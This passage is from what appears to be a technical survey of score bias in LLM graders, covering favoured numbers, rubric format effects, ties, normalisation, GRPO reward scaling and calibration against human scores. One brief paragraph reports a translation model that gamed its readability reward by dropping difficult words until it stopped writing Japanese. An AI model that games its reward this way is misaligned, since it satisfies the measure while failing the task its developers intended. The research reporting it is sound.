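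A grader that favours a few numbers can have a normal-looking mean and spread, as in the last row of the opening table, while losing most of the scale's resolution. Rescaling can move Haiku's two values anywhere on the scale, but it can't create more values. Skipped categories can also produce the disordered rating thresholds that Sachdeva and Boudol found in their hate speech survey.

Models differ in which scores they give most often. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score of 5 to more than half of the responses in two benchmarks, while GPT-4o tended to give 4 on the same benchmarks.

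Some of this preference may be unrelated to the text being graded. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five small open models for a random whole number within the range of a grading scale and recorded the probability of each number. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus 7B favoured the highest numbers, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended to pick 1. These preferences changed with the range and when the prompt also described a grading task.

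The researchers used these preferences to correct the grading. A language model computes a raw value $\ell(y)$ for each possible score $y$ and converts those values into probabilities with a function called softmax. The correction adds a term that is positive for neglected numbers and negative for favourites:

$$\tilde{P}(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\ell(y) + \lambda B(y)\big), \qquad B(y) = \log \frac{U(y)}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}$$

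$U(y)$ is the probability of $y$ if all numbers were equally likely, $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is its probability when the model picks at random, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. For example, if a model picking at random from the six numbers 0 to 5 chooses 1 with probability one half instead of one sixth, the correction at $\lambda = 1$ cuts the weight of a score of 1 to a third of its original value.

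The average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72 on a test of sentence similarity, but about four fifths of that gain came from Llama, which had started near zero. The average rose from 0.34 to 0.38 on summaries, and only from 0.13 to 0.14 on the helpfulness of chatbot responses.

The helpfulness result shows a weakness in the method. Most of the models gave nearly everything a 3 for helpfulness, but they seldom picked 3 as a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. The random number a model picks most often is evidently not always the grade it gives most often. The method also needs some human-scored examples to choose $\lambda$, and Asato and colleagues found that the value that worked best on those examples did not always work best on new ones.

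LLM graders' overuse of certain scores may come partly from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this training in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* and found that it increased the overuse. Of the three remedies they tried, changing the score range helped most.

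### How the format moves scores

If graders tend to give certain numbers, changing how a prompt numbers its categories should change their scores even when the descriptions stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues tested this with five graders. On one benchmark of 2,780 responses, listing the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18% and 31% respectively. Most graders' overall score distributions kept roughly the same shape, so the changes to individual scores mostly offset one another.

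Scored examples in a prompt can influence the graders' scores more strongly. When the prompt included a sample answer scored between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give scores close to that number. A sample answer scored 5 didn't have this effect, and it brought the graders closest to the human scores.

Some of those scores would have changed anyway on a second call. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separated this variation from the effect of reversing the scale. Seven graders scored the material in five benchmarks with the usual rubric, then with the numbers reversed so that 1 meant excellent, and then with the usual rubric again. On a 1–5 scale, subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it back to the usual scale. They measured bias by how much less often a grader's scores matched between the usual and reversed rubrics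 than between the two runs with the usual rubric.

Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. The drop has to be measured from each grader's agreement across identical runs, which varies. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in both directions 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 82% of the time. Across identical runs, their agreement was 98% and 86%, so reversal lowered it by 17 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4. Most graders were least affected when they checked a summary's facts against the source article, and more affected when they judged its coherence or relevance.

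A grader that leans towards 4 whatever the rubric says will be generous on a 1–5 scale and harsh on the reversed scale, where a 4 converts to 6 − 4 = 2. Averaging the scores from the two scales cancels some of this bias. It improved agreement with human ratings of individual responses in 13 of 14 cases, though by small amounts. Some of the improvement may come from averaging two whole numbers, which allows half points and so breaks ties.

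The length of the scale can also affect how closely models agree with humans. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, all with fractions allowed. They compared the average model score with the average human score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, like weighted kappa, falls when one group scores higher overall. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

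This is modest evidence for 0–5, because its lead over 0–100 is tiny and the ranking depended on the material. The 0–10 scale was best for open-ended chatbot answers, and 0–100 was best for sentence similarity. The students also rescored everything on each scale, so some of the difference may come from their scoring. The evidence is stronger that the scales are not interchangeable. After conversion to a common range, each model's scores on the three scales agreed well for sentence similarity and toxicity (around 0.95), but less well for open-ended answers (0.74).

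An unusual scale range can change a grader's scores substantially. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* compared seventeen graders' scores on a five-point scale with their scores on a scale with a shifted range, after converting both to 0–100. GPT-5.4's scores moved by 3.7 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B's by 56.5. Model size did not reliably predict the change. Qwen3-8B's scores moved by 7.9 points and those of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B by 41.3.

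In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) found that the score range biases models from the same family in similar ways. Comparing a grader's probabilities with those of another model in its family can therefore cancel part of the shared bias. On summaries, this raised the average rank correlation with human scores by up to 11.7% of its previous value.

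### Ties and probability-weighted scoring

Every kind of crowding produces ties. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each grader scored GPT-4's preferred response higher than the other, and how often it scored it at least as high. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of ties.

| Grader | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
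| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A longer scale breaks ties between outputs, but this helps only if the grader can tell the outputs apart. Llama resolved most of its broken ties correctly. InternLM broke about half of its ties and got about half of those right, which is no better than chance.

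Accuracy figures can conceal how often a grader gives tied scores. If software breaks ties at random, a grader that is right 40% of the time, wrong 10% and tied 50% will have an accuracy of 65%.

Probability-weighted scoring recovers information that the written score discards. Just before a model writes its score, it has a probability for each possible number. The usual method keeps one number, either the most likely or a random draw. The weighted method takes the average of all of them:

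$$S(x) = \sum_{s} s \cdot p(s \mid x)$$

Here $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives output $x$ the score $s$. Suppose graders C and D both score two answers from 1 to 5, and D is exactly one point more severe.

| | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader C, first answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Grader C, second answer | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |
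| Grader D, first answer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Grader D, second answer | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |

Both graders tie the two answers if we use only the most likely score. Many different sets of probabilities share the same most likely score, so keeping only that score discards the differences between them (*TrustJudge*, 2025). The weighted scores break both ties and put the first answer ahead, but D still scores each answer one point lower than C does.

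In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, weighting helped where ties were the problem. Across ten benchmarks, it raised average accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4, with ties in the unweighted scores broken at random. It hardly changed the scores' correlations with ratings of single responses.

Weighting also failed for some graders. Qwen3 14B fell from 0.74 to 0.64, apparently because its probabilities were a poor guide to quality, and Prometheus produced no usable scores because it didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that not asking for reasoning before the score spread the probabilities more widely and often improved the results, especially for weighted scores. After writing reasoning that supports a 4, a model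 probably puts nearly all its probability on 4, so weighting changes the score very little.

Weighting scores by their probabilities doesn't remove a grader's preference for certain numbers, since a number that is too likely gets too much weight. Asato and colleagues used weighted scores throughout and still had a bias to correct. Weighted scores can also remain crowded together. Those from Llama and Selene-1 varied little from one response to another. Girrbach and colleagues point out that weighted scores can be stretched and shifted without changing their order. But the probabilities alone don't determine how far to stretch or shift them.

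## Normalising scores within each grader

A team with scores from several graders usually wants one number per output, and the simplest method is to average the scores. Whether severity distorts the average depends on which grader scored which output.

### Averaging raw scores

Take a straight-line version of the earlier model of a score:

$$s_{ij} = a_j + b_j q_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of output $i$, $a_j$ is grader $j$'s offset, $b_j$ is the number of points that grader $j$ adds for each unit of quality, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. If the same graders score outputs $i$ and $k$, the difference between the two average scores is

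$$\bar s_i - \bar s_k = \bar b\,(q_i - q_k) + (\bar e_i - \bar e_k)$$

where a bar means an average over the graders. Each offset appears in both averages, so it cancels. This is why severity doesn't affect the order in a crossed design.

The slopes $b_j$ don't cancel. They don't change the order of the outputs if all graders perceive the same quality $q_i$, but graders often disagree. If $q_{ij}$ is grader $j$'s own assessment of output $i$, the first term becomes the average over graders of $b_j(q_{ij} - q_{kj})$, so graders with larger slopes have more weight.

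Suppose grader A gives output X a 7 and output Y an 8, while grader B gives X a 6 and Y a 4. The raw averages are 6.5 for X and 6 for Y, so X ranks first because B's two-point gap is larger than A's one-point gap. But A's scores usually vary less than B's. On the five answers that both graders scored earlier, A's standard deviation was 1.02 and B's was 2.42. Dividing each gap by the grader's standard deviation gives 0.98 in favour of Y from A and 0.83 in favour of X from B, which puts Y narrowly ahead.

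Neither result is automatically the right one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the graders roughly equal influence, which makes sense if they are equally good. However, if the errors are unrelated to quality, the variance of a grader's scores has two parts:

$$\mathrm{var}(s_j) = b_j^2\,\mathrm{var}(q) + \mathrm{var}(e_j)$$

B's scores may vary more because B responds more strongly to quality, or because B is noisier. If B responds more strongly to quality, shrinking its scores may throw away good information. If B is noisier, even giving its scores equal influence may be too much.

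### Four ways to rescale

Four methods of normalisation are common. In the table, $m_j$ and $d_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of grader $j$'s scores.

| Method | Calculation for a score $s$ | How graders' scales may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | $s - m_j$ | By a constant |
| Z-score | $(s - m_j)/d_j$ | By a constant and a multiplier |
| Min-max scaling | $(s - \min_j)/(\max_j - \min_j)$ | By a constant and a multiplier |
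| Percentile | Share of the grader's scores below $s$, plus half the share equal to $s$ | By any increasing curve |

All four methods also assume that the graders scored material of similar quality. Mean-centring needs only the average quality to match, z-scores need the spread to match as well, and min-max scaling needs the best and worst outputs to match. Percentiles need the whole distribution of quality to match.

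Here are the results for the five answers, with A's value before B's:

| | Raw | Mean-centred | Z-score | Min-max | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9, 8 | 1.4, 3.4 | 1.37, 1.41 | 1, 1 | 90, 90 |
| Answer 2 | 8, 6 | 0.4, 1.4 | 0.39, 0.58 | 0.67, 0.71 | 60, 70 |
| Answer 3 | 8, 5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.39, 0.17 | 0.67, 0.57 | 60, 50 |
| Answer 4 | 7, 3 | −0.6, −1.6 | −0.59, −0.66 | 0.33, 0.29 | 30, 30 |
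| Answer 5 | 6, 1 | −1.6, −3.6 | −1.57, −1.49 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Mean-centring removes the three-point difference in severity but leaves B's wider spread. The other methods bring the two graders' scores close together, but none of them breaks A's tie between answers 2 and 3. Percentiles also discard the distances between scores. B's neighbouring answers are always 20 percentile points apart, although some differ by one raw point and others by two.

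If a grader is lenient on weak work and harsh on strong work, as Sunkavalli found on some essay tasks, its scores are compressed, and mean-centring doesn't change that. Z-scores can undo the compression if it is even along the scale. Percentiles can undo it even if it is uneven, as long as the grader hasn't given different outputs the same score.

A common variant of min-max scaling uses the ends of the printed scale, such as 1 and 10, instead of the grader's own lowest and highest scores. This only changes the units. A's average becomes 0.73 and B's 0.40, so B still looks much harsher. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining graders, puts scores on a common 0–1 range because its datasets use different scales, which is a separate problem from severity.

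Normalisation also discards the overall level of the scores. If every answer improves by one point, the grader's mean also rises by one point and the normalised scores stay the same. Normalised scores can't show an improvement over time or whether an answer meets a fixed standard. Some evaluators recover a level through calibration, by mapping percentiles onto a distribution of human scores, as *ActTraitBench* (2026) does for personality ratings.

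Normalisation also cannot reveal an error that all the graders share. The statistical model in *CyclicJudge* (2026) defines each grader's offset relative to the panel's average, so if the whole panel is too generous, the score of the system under test will be too high.

### When graders score different outputs

Suppose A scores only system 1 and averages 7, while B scores only system 2 and averages 5. If both slopes equal 1, then, apart from random error,

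$$7 - 5 = (a_A - a_B) + (\bar q_1 - \bar q_2)$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. If A and B are equally severe, system 1 is two points better. If B is three points more severe, as on the five answers above, system 2 is one point better.

Normalising doesn't help here, because it removes the difference between the systems along with the difference between the graders, which the raw averages mix together. A's z-scores average zero by construction, and so do B's, so the two systems tie however different they are. The same happens with mean-centred scores and with percentiles, which average 50 for both systems.

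This problem has a long history in human evaluation of machine translation. WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, adopted scores from 0 to 100 as its main human assessment in 2017, and its organisers converted each annotator's scores into z-scores. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, questioned whether this removed only differences between annotators. If an annotator's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 has a z-score of 0. If they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, it has a z-score of 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it has a z-score of −0.39. The annotator may be equally severe in all three cases but have received a very bad translation in the second and a very good one in the third.

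The early WMT tasks mostly avoided this because nearly every task contained translations from every system. In 2019 the organisers introduced tasks made of whole documents, so that annotators could judge sentences in context. A task of about 100 sentences then often couldn't fit every system, and some systems were judged alongside stronger competitors than others.

Knowles tested the effect by deleting one system and recalculating everything. If z-scores corrected only for the annotators, the remaining systems should keep their order. Deleting the top system changed the order in 17 of 25 document-based rankings, but in none of 21 rankings based on separate sentences. Many of the changes were swaps between systems with nearly equal scores. But in one English–German ranking, artificially lowering the scores of the human translations changed one system from significantly worse than another to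 significantly better.

Raw averages would pass this test automatically, because deleting one system doesn't change the others' raw scores. But they would still be affected by each annotator's severity. The test therefore shows that z-scores depend on which other systems are included, but it doesn't show that raw scores are better.

### Random assignment and shared outputs

Assigning outputs to graders at random makes the quality of each grader's batch equal on average, but any particular batch may be unusually good or bad. Suppose again that the slopes are equal, and ignore random error. A raw score is then wrong by the grader's offset, which varies across graders with variance $\sigma_a^2$. Subtracting the grader's mean removes that error but adds a new one, because the mean also contains the average quality of the $n$ outputs in the batch. The variance of this new error is $\sigma_q^2/n$,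 where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality. Mean-centring therefore reduces the error only if

$$n > \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_a^2}$$

In Sunkavalli's study, the variance between essays, including differences between writing tasks, was 14,552, about 3.6 times the variance between graders given earlier. The break-even point is therefore about four essays per grader. LLM graders often score hundreds of outputs each, so randomly assigned batches should usually be large enough for mean-centring. Estimating each grader's standard deviation as well takes more data.

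Human peer review is much less suited to normalisation, because each reviewer reads only a few papers. John Langford, programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reported that the organisers had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". His explanation was that the papers a reviewer received varied in quality much more than reviewers varied in their habits. In the formula, this difference makes the break-even number of papers large.

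Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote Langford's report and add a second objection. Simple corrections assume that reviewers' scales differ by a constant or a multiplier, but real differences can be much less regular. For example, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9.

They also proved that random assignment preserves some information even when each reviewer scores only one item and the scales differ arbitrarily. In the table, answer 2 is better than answer 4. If A scores answer 2 and B scores answer 4, the scores are 8 and 3, so the better answer gets the higher score. If they swap, answer 4 gets 7 and answer 2 gets 6, so the worse answer gets the higher score. Always choosing the higher score is right half the time, but the gap is 5 points when that choice is right and only 1 point when it's wrong.

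Wang and Shah's rule therefore chooses the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap $g$. One version uses

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

In this example, the rule is right 92% of the time under the first assignment and 25% under the second, or 58% overall. It is right more than half the time for any pair of increasing scales, although the margin can be tiny.

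A better design has the same grader score every system's output for a given input. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate repeated studies, and measured how often all the significant differences between systems in one study kept their direction in another. For English–German, giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled that rate, compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction.

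Z-scores added a smaller gain on top of this design but helped much more when the assignment was unrestricted or a few raters did most of the rating, so Riley and colleagues recommend them only weakly. They also point out that a more stable ranking isn't necessarily closer to the true one.

If graders can't all score everything, they can still score a shared set. Knowles suggested using each annotator's mean and standard deviation on such a set to convert their other scores to z-scores. If we do this with the five answers, and A then gives system 1 an average of 8 while B gives system 2 an average of 6, the z-scores are (8 − 7.6)/1.02 = 0.39 and (6 − 4.6)/2.42 = 0.58, so system 2 is ahead despite its lower raw score. Five answers are too few in practice, and the shared set has to resemble the rest of the material, because graders may use the scale differently on other outputs. Where the sets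 of outputs that graders score overlap only partly, Rasch models can estimate severity and quality together.

*Calibration and Context in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* used shared scores that WMT's organisers collected in 2022 and found that small features of the scoring interface could influence annotators' behaviour. An annotator's mean and standard deviation therefore depend on the interface, much as an LLM grader's depend on its prompt.

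### Twelve models grading one another

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, tested how much normalisation matters in a nearly complete crossed design. Twelve models wrote 35 questions each, answered all 420, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. In the main run, the researchers hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and ignored models' scores for their own answers, which left 55,440 scores. The prompt told the graders to use the full range and avoid clustering at 7 and 8, but the graders still differed markedly in generosity.

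Margalit and colleagues recalculated the ranking twice, once by converting each grader's scores to z-scores and once with an additive severity model, which estimates one offset per grader and one value per answer at the same time.

| Correction | Rank correlation with the raw ranking | Largest change in position |
|---|---|---|
| Z-scores | 0.979 | Two places |
| Additive severity model | 0.993 | One place |

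The top five models kept their order under both corrections. Severity had so little effect because, as the averaging derivation shows, offsets would cancel completely if every model scored every answer, and the only scores missing here are the models' scores for their own answers. Each model's average therefore includes the offsets of the other eleven. If one model is three points more severe than another, it gains 3/11, or about 0.27 points, relative to the other because its average leaves out its own harsh scores.

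The models with the highest scores from their peers also tended to be the harshest graders (the correlation between generosity and peer score was −0.685). Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because models don't grade their own answers. A strong model therefore grades slightly weaker work than the others do, and a harsh model doesn't receive its own low scores. If quality and severity were unrelated and varied equally, these two effects would produce a correlation of about −0.18. The rest may be because better models have higher standards, but twelve models are too few to establish that.

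The aggregation method mattered more than normalisation. When Margalit and colleagues converted the same scores into wins and losses and calculated Elo ratings, the correlation with the raw ranking fell to 0.755. Some of the change may be an artefact, because the type of Elo they used depends on the order of the comparisons. A stable ranking also doesn't mean that the graders are right. On 540 answers that one of the researchers also marked, the human and peer scores had a correlation of only 0.52.

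### Outliers, changing pools and tiny spreads

Even in a crossed design, normalised scores depend on which outputs are in the pool. Suppose someone adds a blank answer to the original five and grader A gives it a 1. Answer 5, which still has a raw score of 6, rises from 0 to 0.63 under min-max scaling and from −1.57 to −0.19 as a z-score. Its percentile rises only from 10 to 25, because percentiles depend only on the order of the scores.

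The same thing happens when the pool changes from week to week. If a team recalculates the mean and standard deviation for each new batch, an old answer's normalised score can rise or fall even though its text and raw score stay the same. Reusing the mean and standard deviation from a fixed set of outputs avoids this.

Z-scores also break down when a grader hardly varies its scores. If the standard deviation is zero, the formula divides by zero. WMT's organisers therefore removed annotators who gave everything the same score, and *VoirDire* (2026) does the same with LLM graders before combining them. Graders that are almost constant can do more damage. If a grader gives 99 answers an 8 and one answer a 9, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the 9 has a z-score of almost 10, compared with 1.41 for the answer B scored highest. In an average of z-scores, that one unusual score could decide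 which answer comes first.

### Normalised rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding its better responses, and the reward can come from an LLM grader. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt. It then converts their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into "advantages", which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response:

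$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

An advantage is a z-score within one group, so adding three points to every reward doesn't change it. If the same grader scores the whole group, its overall severity can't affect training. Differences in severity would not cancel if different graders scored different responses in the group.

The weakness of dividing by the standard deviation, described above, is severe here because the groups are small. With two responses whose rewards differ, the advantages are always +0.71 and −0.71, whatever the size of the gap. If seven of eight responses have equal rewards and the eighth has a slightly higher one, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that one correct response and seven wrong ones would get the same advantages.

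LLM graders often give nearly everything the same score, so a one-point difference may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that not dividing by the standard deviation improved training with noisy, finely graded rewards, but made little difference when rewards were exact right-or-wrong checks. Subtracting the mean is enough to remove severity.

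When there are several rewards, the usual approach is to add them and then normalise the sum, which lets the reward with the largest spread dominate. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the final advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the sum. For two uncorrelated graders with the spreads of A and B, the correlations would be 0.39 and 0.92. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

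In one of their experiments, a small Llama model learned to translate English into readable Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Normalising the two scores separately prevented this. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the resulting translations in 69% of comparisons with the untrained model's, against 36% for ordinary GRPO.

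*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the total across the whole training batch. It outperformed ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. The rewards measured things such as correctness, format and length, so the results show the benefit of balancing different goals more than of reconciling graders that share a rubric. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applied the same method to two automatic graders of generated images, one for faithfulness to the prompt and one for general appeal. Training on both graders improved faithfulness more than training on the faithfulness grader alone.

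Averaging several LLM graders that share a rubric has had mixed results. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The model scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1. When the reward was the plain average of the two graders' ratings, it scored 0.307, worse than with DeepSeek alone. The score rose to 0.347 when they set the advantages to zero for the roughly 5% of responses on which the graders disagreed most.

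That filter removes a response when the gap between its two raw ratings exceeds 30% of the scale's range, so it can remove responses because one grader is more severe, even when the graders agree about quality. Graders A and B never rank two answers in opposite orders, but on a 1–10 scale the filter would remove three of their five answers. If the researchers mean-centred each grader's ratings first, it would remove none.

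## Calibrating graders against human-scored examples

Calibration compares each grader's scores with human scores for the same outputs. It shows whether the five answers deserve an average of 7.6, 4.6 or something else, which normalisation can't do. Suppose human readers gave the five answers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3, an average of 5.8. Relative to these readers, A is 1.8 points too lenient and B is 1.2 points too severe.

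### Drawing the anchor set

Calibration starts with an anchor set, which evaluators should draw at random from the outputs they want to grade. Humans score it, and so does each grader, using the final prompt and scale. For each grader, the evaluators then fit a map from its scores to the human scores and test the map on human-scored outputs not used in the fitting. Without that test, they can't tell whether the map reflects how the grader scores in general or only chance features of the anchor set.

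The anchors need to come from the target population because the right map depends on the mix of outputs. A 7 from an error-prone grader is more likely to be an overrated poor output when most outputs are poor than when most are good. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured this effect on pairs of chatbot answers in which the first answer was better about 51% of the time. The calibrated estimate of the first answer's win rate was 14 percentage points too low when it won only 30% of the pairs in the anchor set, and 14 points too high when it won 70%.

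Evaluators sometimes have good reason to oversample certain outputs, such as essays near the pass mark. They then have to weight the anchors so that the weighted set matches the population.

### Four maps

In the table, $m_j$ and $d_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of grader $j$'s scores on the anchors, and $m_h$ and $d_h$ are those of the human scores. $F_j(s)$ is the percentile of score $s$ among the grader's scores, and $F_h^{-1}$ converts a percentile into a human score.

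| Map | Calibrated value of a score $s$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | $s + (m_h - m_j)$ | The scales differ by a constant |
| Linear equating | $m_h + \frac{d_h}{d_j}(s - m_j)$ | The scales differ by a constant and a multiplier |
| Equipercentile (quantile) mapping | $F_h^{-1}(F_j(s))$ | The scales differ by some increasing curve |
| Isotonic regression | $f(s)$, where $f$ is the increasing function that minimises $\sum_i (h_i - f(s_i))^2$ | The average human score never falls as the grader's score rises |

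Here are the results for the five answers, with A's value before B's:

| | Human | Raw | Mean offset | Linear equating | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 8 | 9, 8 | 7.2, 9.2 | 8.2, 8.2 | 8, 8 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 8, 6 | 6.2, 7.2 | 6.5, 6.8 | 6.5, 7 |
| Answer 3 | 6 | 8, 5 | 6.2, 6.2 | 6.5, 6.1 | 6.5, 6 |
| Answer 4 | 5 | 7, 3 | 5.2, 4.2 | 4.8, 4.7 | 5, 5 |
| Answer 5 | 3 | 6, 1 | 4.2, 2.2 | 3.1, 3.2 | 3, 3 |

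The mean offset corrects both averages, but the graders still differ by two points on both the best and the worst answer, because A's scores vary too little and B's too much. Linear equating also corrects the spread, and both graders then give the best answer about 8.2. At a cut score of 7, both now pass only that answer. The humans passed two, so calibrated graders can agree with each other and still both be wrong about an answer near the threshold.

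Equipercentile mapping reproduces the human scores exactly for grader B, and for grader A except where A tied two answers. With only five anchors, this fit is not good evidence that the mapping is accurate, because a mapping this flexible will match every anchor whenever the grader and the humans rank the answers in the same order.

Isotonic regression and equipercentile mapping can give the same scores when the grader and the humans rank the outputs in the same order, but they differ when the rankings disagree. Suppose a grader gives four outputs 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the humans give them 3, 6, 4 and 8. Equipercentile mapping doesn't use the information about which output got which human score. It sorts the human scores and matches them to the grader's scores from lowest to highest, which gives 3, 4, 6 and 8. Isotonic regression keeps each output's two scores paired. The human scores fall from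 6 to 4 where the grader's rise from 5 to 6, so it replaces both human scores with their average, which gives 3, 5, 5 and 8.

This pooling produces a step function, so some outputs that the grader scored differently receive the same calibrated score. The anchors' calibrated scores have exactly the same average as their human scores. The function is flat beyond the lowest and highest anchors, so an output that the grader scores above every anchor receives the same calibrated score as the highest anchor.

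### Equating and regression

Linear equating and equipercentile mapping are forms of equating, which gives the calibrated scores the same distribution as the human ones. Regression instead predicts the human score of each output as closely as possible. Isotonic regression belongs to this second family, and so does an ordinary least-squares line:

$$\hat h(s) = m_h + r\,\frac{d_h}{d_j}(s - m_j)$$

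Regression differs from linear equating only by the factor $r$, the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. For A and B, $r$ is 0.98 and 0.99, so the two methods give nearly the same results. For Sunkavalli's essay graders, $r$ was about 0.5. If such a grader scores an essay two standard deviations above its own average, equating puts the essay two standard deviations above the human average, while regression puts it only one above.

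This pull towards the mean allows for the luck in extreme scores, so regression is better for predicting an individual score. But regression scores bunch together, which gives a misleading share of outputs above a high cut score. They can also be unfair when different graders mark different students, because excellent essays sent to a less reliable grader get scores closer to the average. Equating avoids the bunching but makes larger errors on individual outputs.

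The size of those errors follows from the correlation. If a straight-line map has slope $b$ and gets the average right, its mean squared error is

$$d_h^2 + b^2 d_j^2 - 2b\,r\,d_h d_j$$

Suppose a straight line with slope $b$ converts an LLM grader's scores to the human scale. Let $d_h$ and $d_j$ be the standard deviations of the human and grader scores, and $r$ their correlation. A mean offset uses $b = 1$. Linear equating uses $b = d_h/d_j$, which gives a mean squared error of $2d_h^2(1-r)$ on the human-scored examples. The least-squares slope, $b = r\,d_h/d_j$, gives $d_h^2(1-r^2)$, the smallest error any straight line can reach on those examples.

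Errors in the human scores increase their spread, $d_h$. Equating to a single human reader therefore stretches the grader's scores to match a spread that is partly noise. Averaging scores from several readers for each anchor reduces the problem.

### How much calibration helps essay graders

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Portuguese essays after completing the pre-registered analyses. Each of 200 random splits set aside 400 essays for testing and drew the anchors from the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the twelve graders, on a scale of 0 to 1000.

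| Calibration | Anchors | Error on held-out essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors removed most of the error that an offset can remove. Estimating the offset from $n$ anchors multiplies the error that a perfect offset would leave by about $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, which is only 1.05 for ten anchors. If a perfect offset would leave an error of 159 points, this formula reproduces all three offset results to within a point.

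Ten anchors are much less adequate for estimating an average. The offset would typically be wrong by about 50 points (159 divided by the square root of ten), and since every essay gets the same offset, grading more essays doesn't reduce that error. With 100 anchors, the error falls to about 16 points.

The poor result for equipercentile mapping is surprising, because the graders had seemed harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and a curved map should correct that better than a constant. Sunkavalli attributes the result to overfitting, but the low correlations between grader and human scores may be enough to explain it. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, the graders' scores about 137, and the average correlation was 0.515. These figures imply root-mean-square errors of 160 points for an offset, 177 for linear equating and 154 for a least-squares line. The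 reported error of 178 for equipercentile mapping is therefore about what equating should produce even with unlimited anchors. The reported error of 154 for what Sunkavalli calls linear equating matches the least-squares figure, so that method was probably regression.

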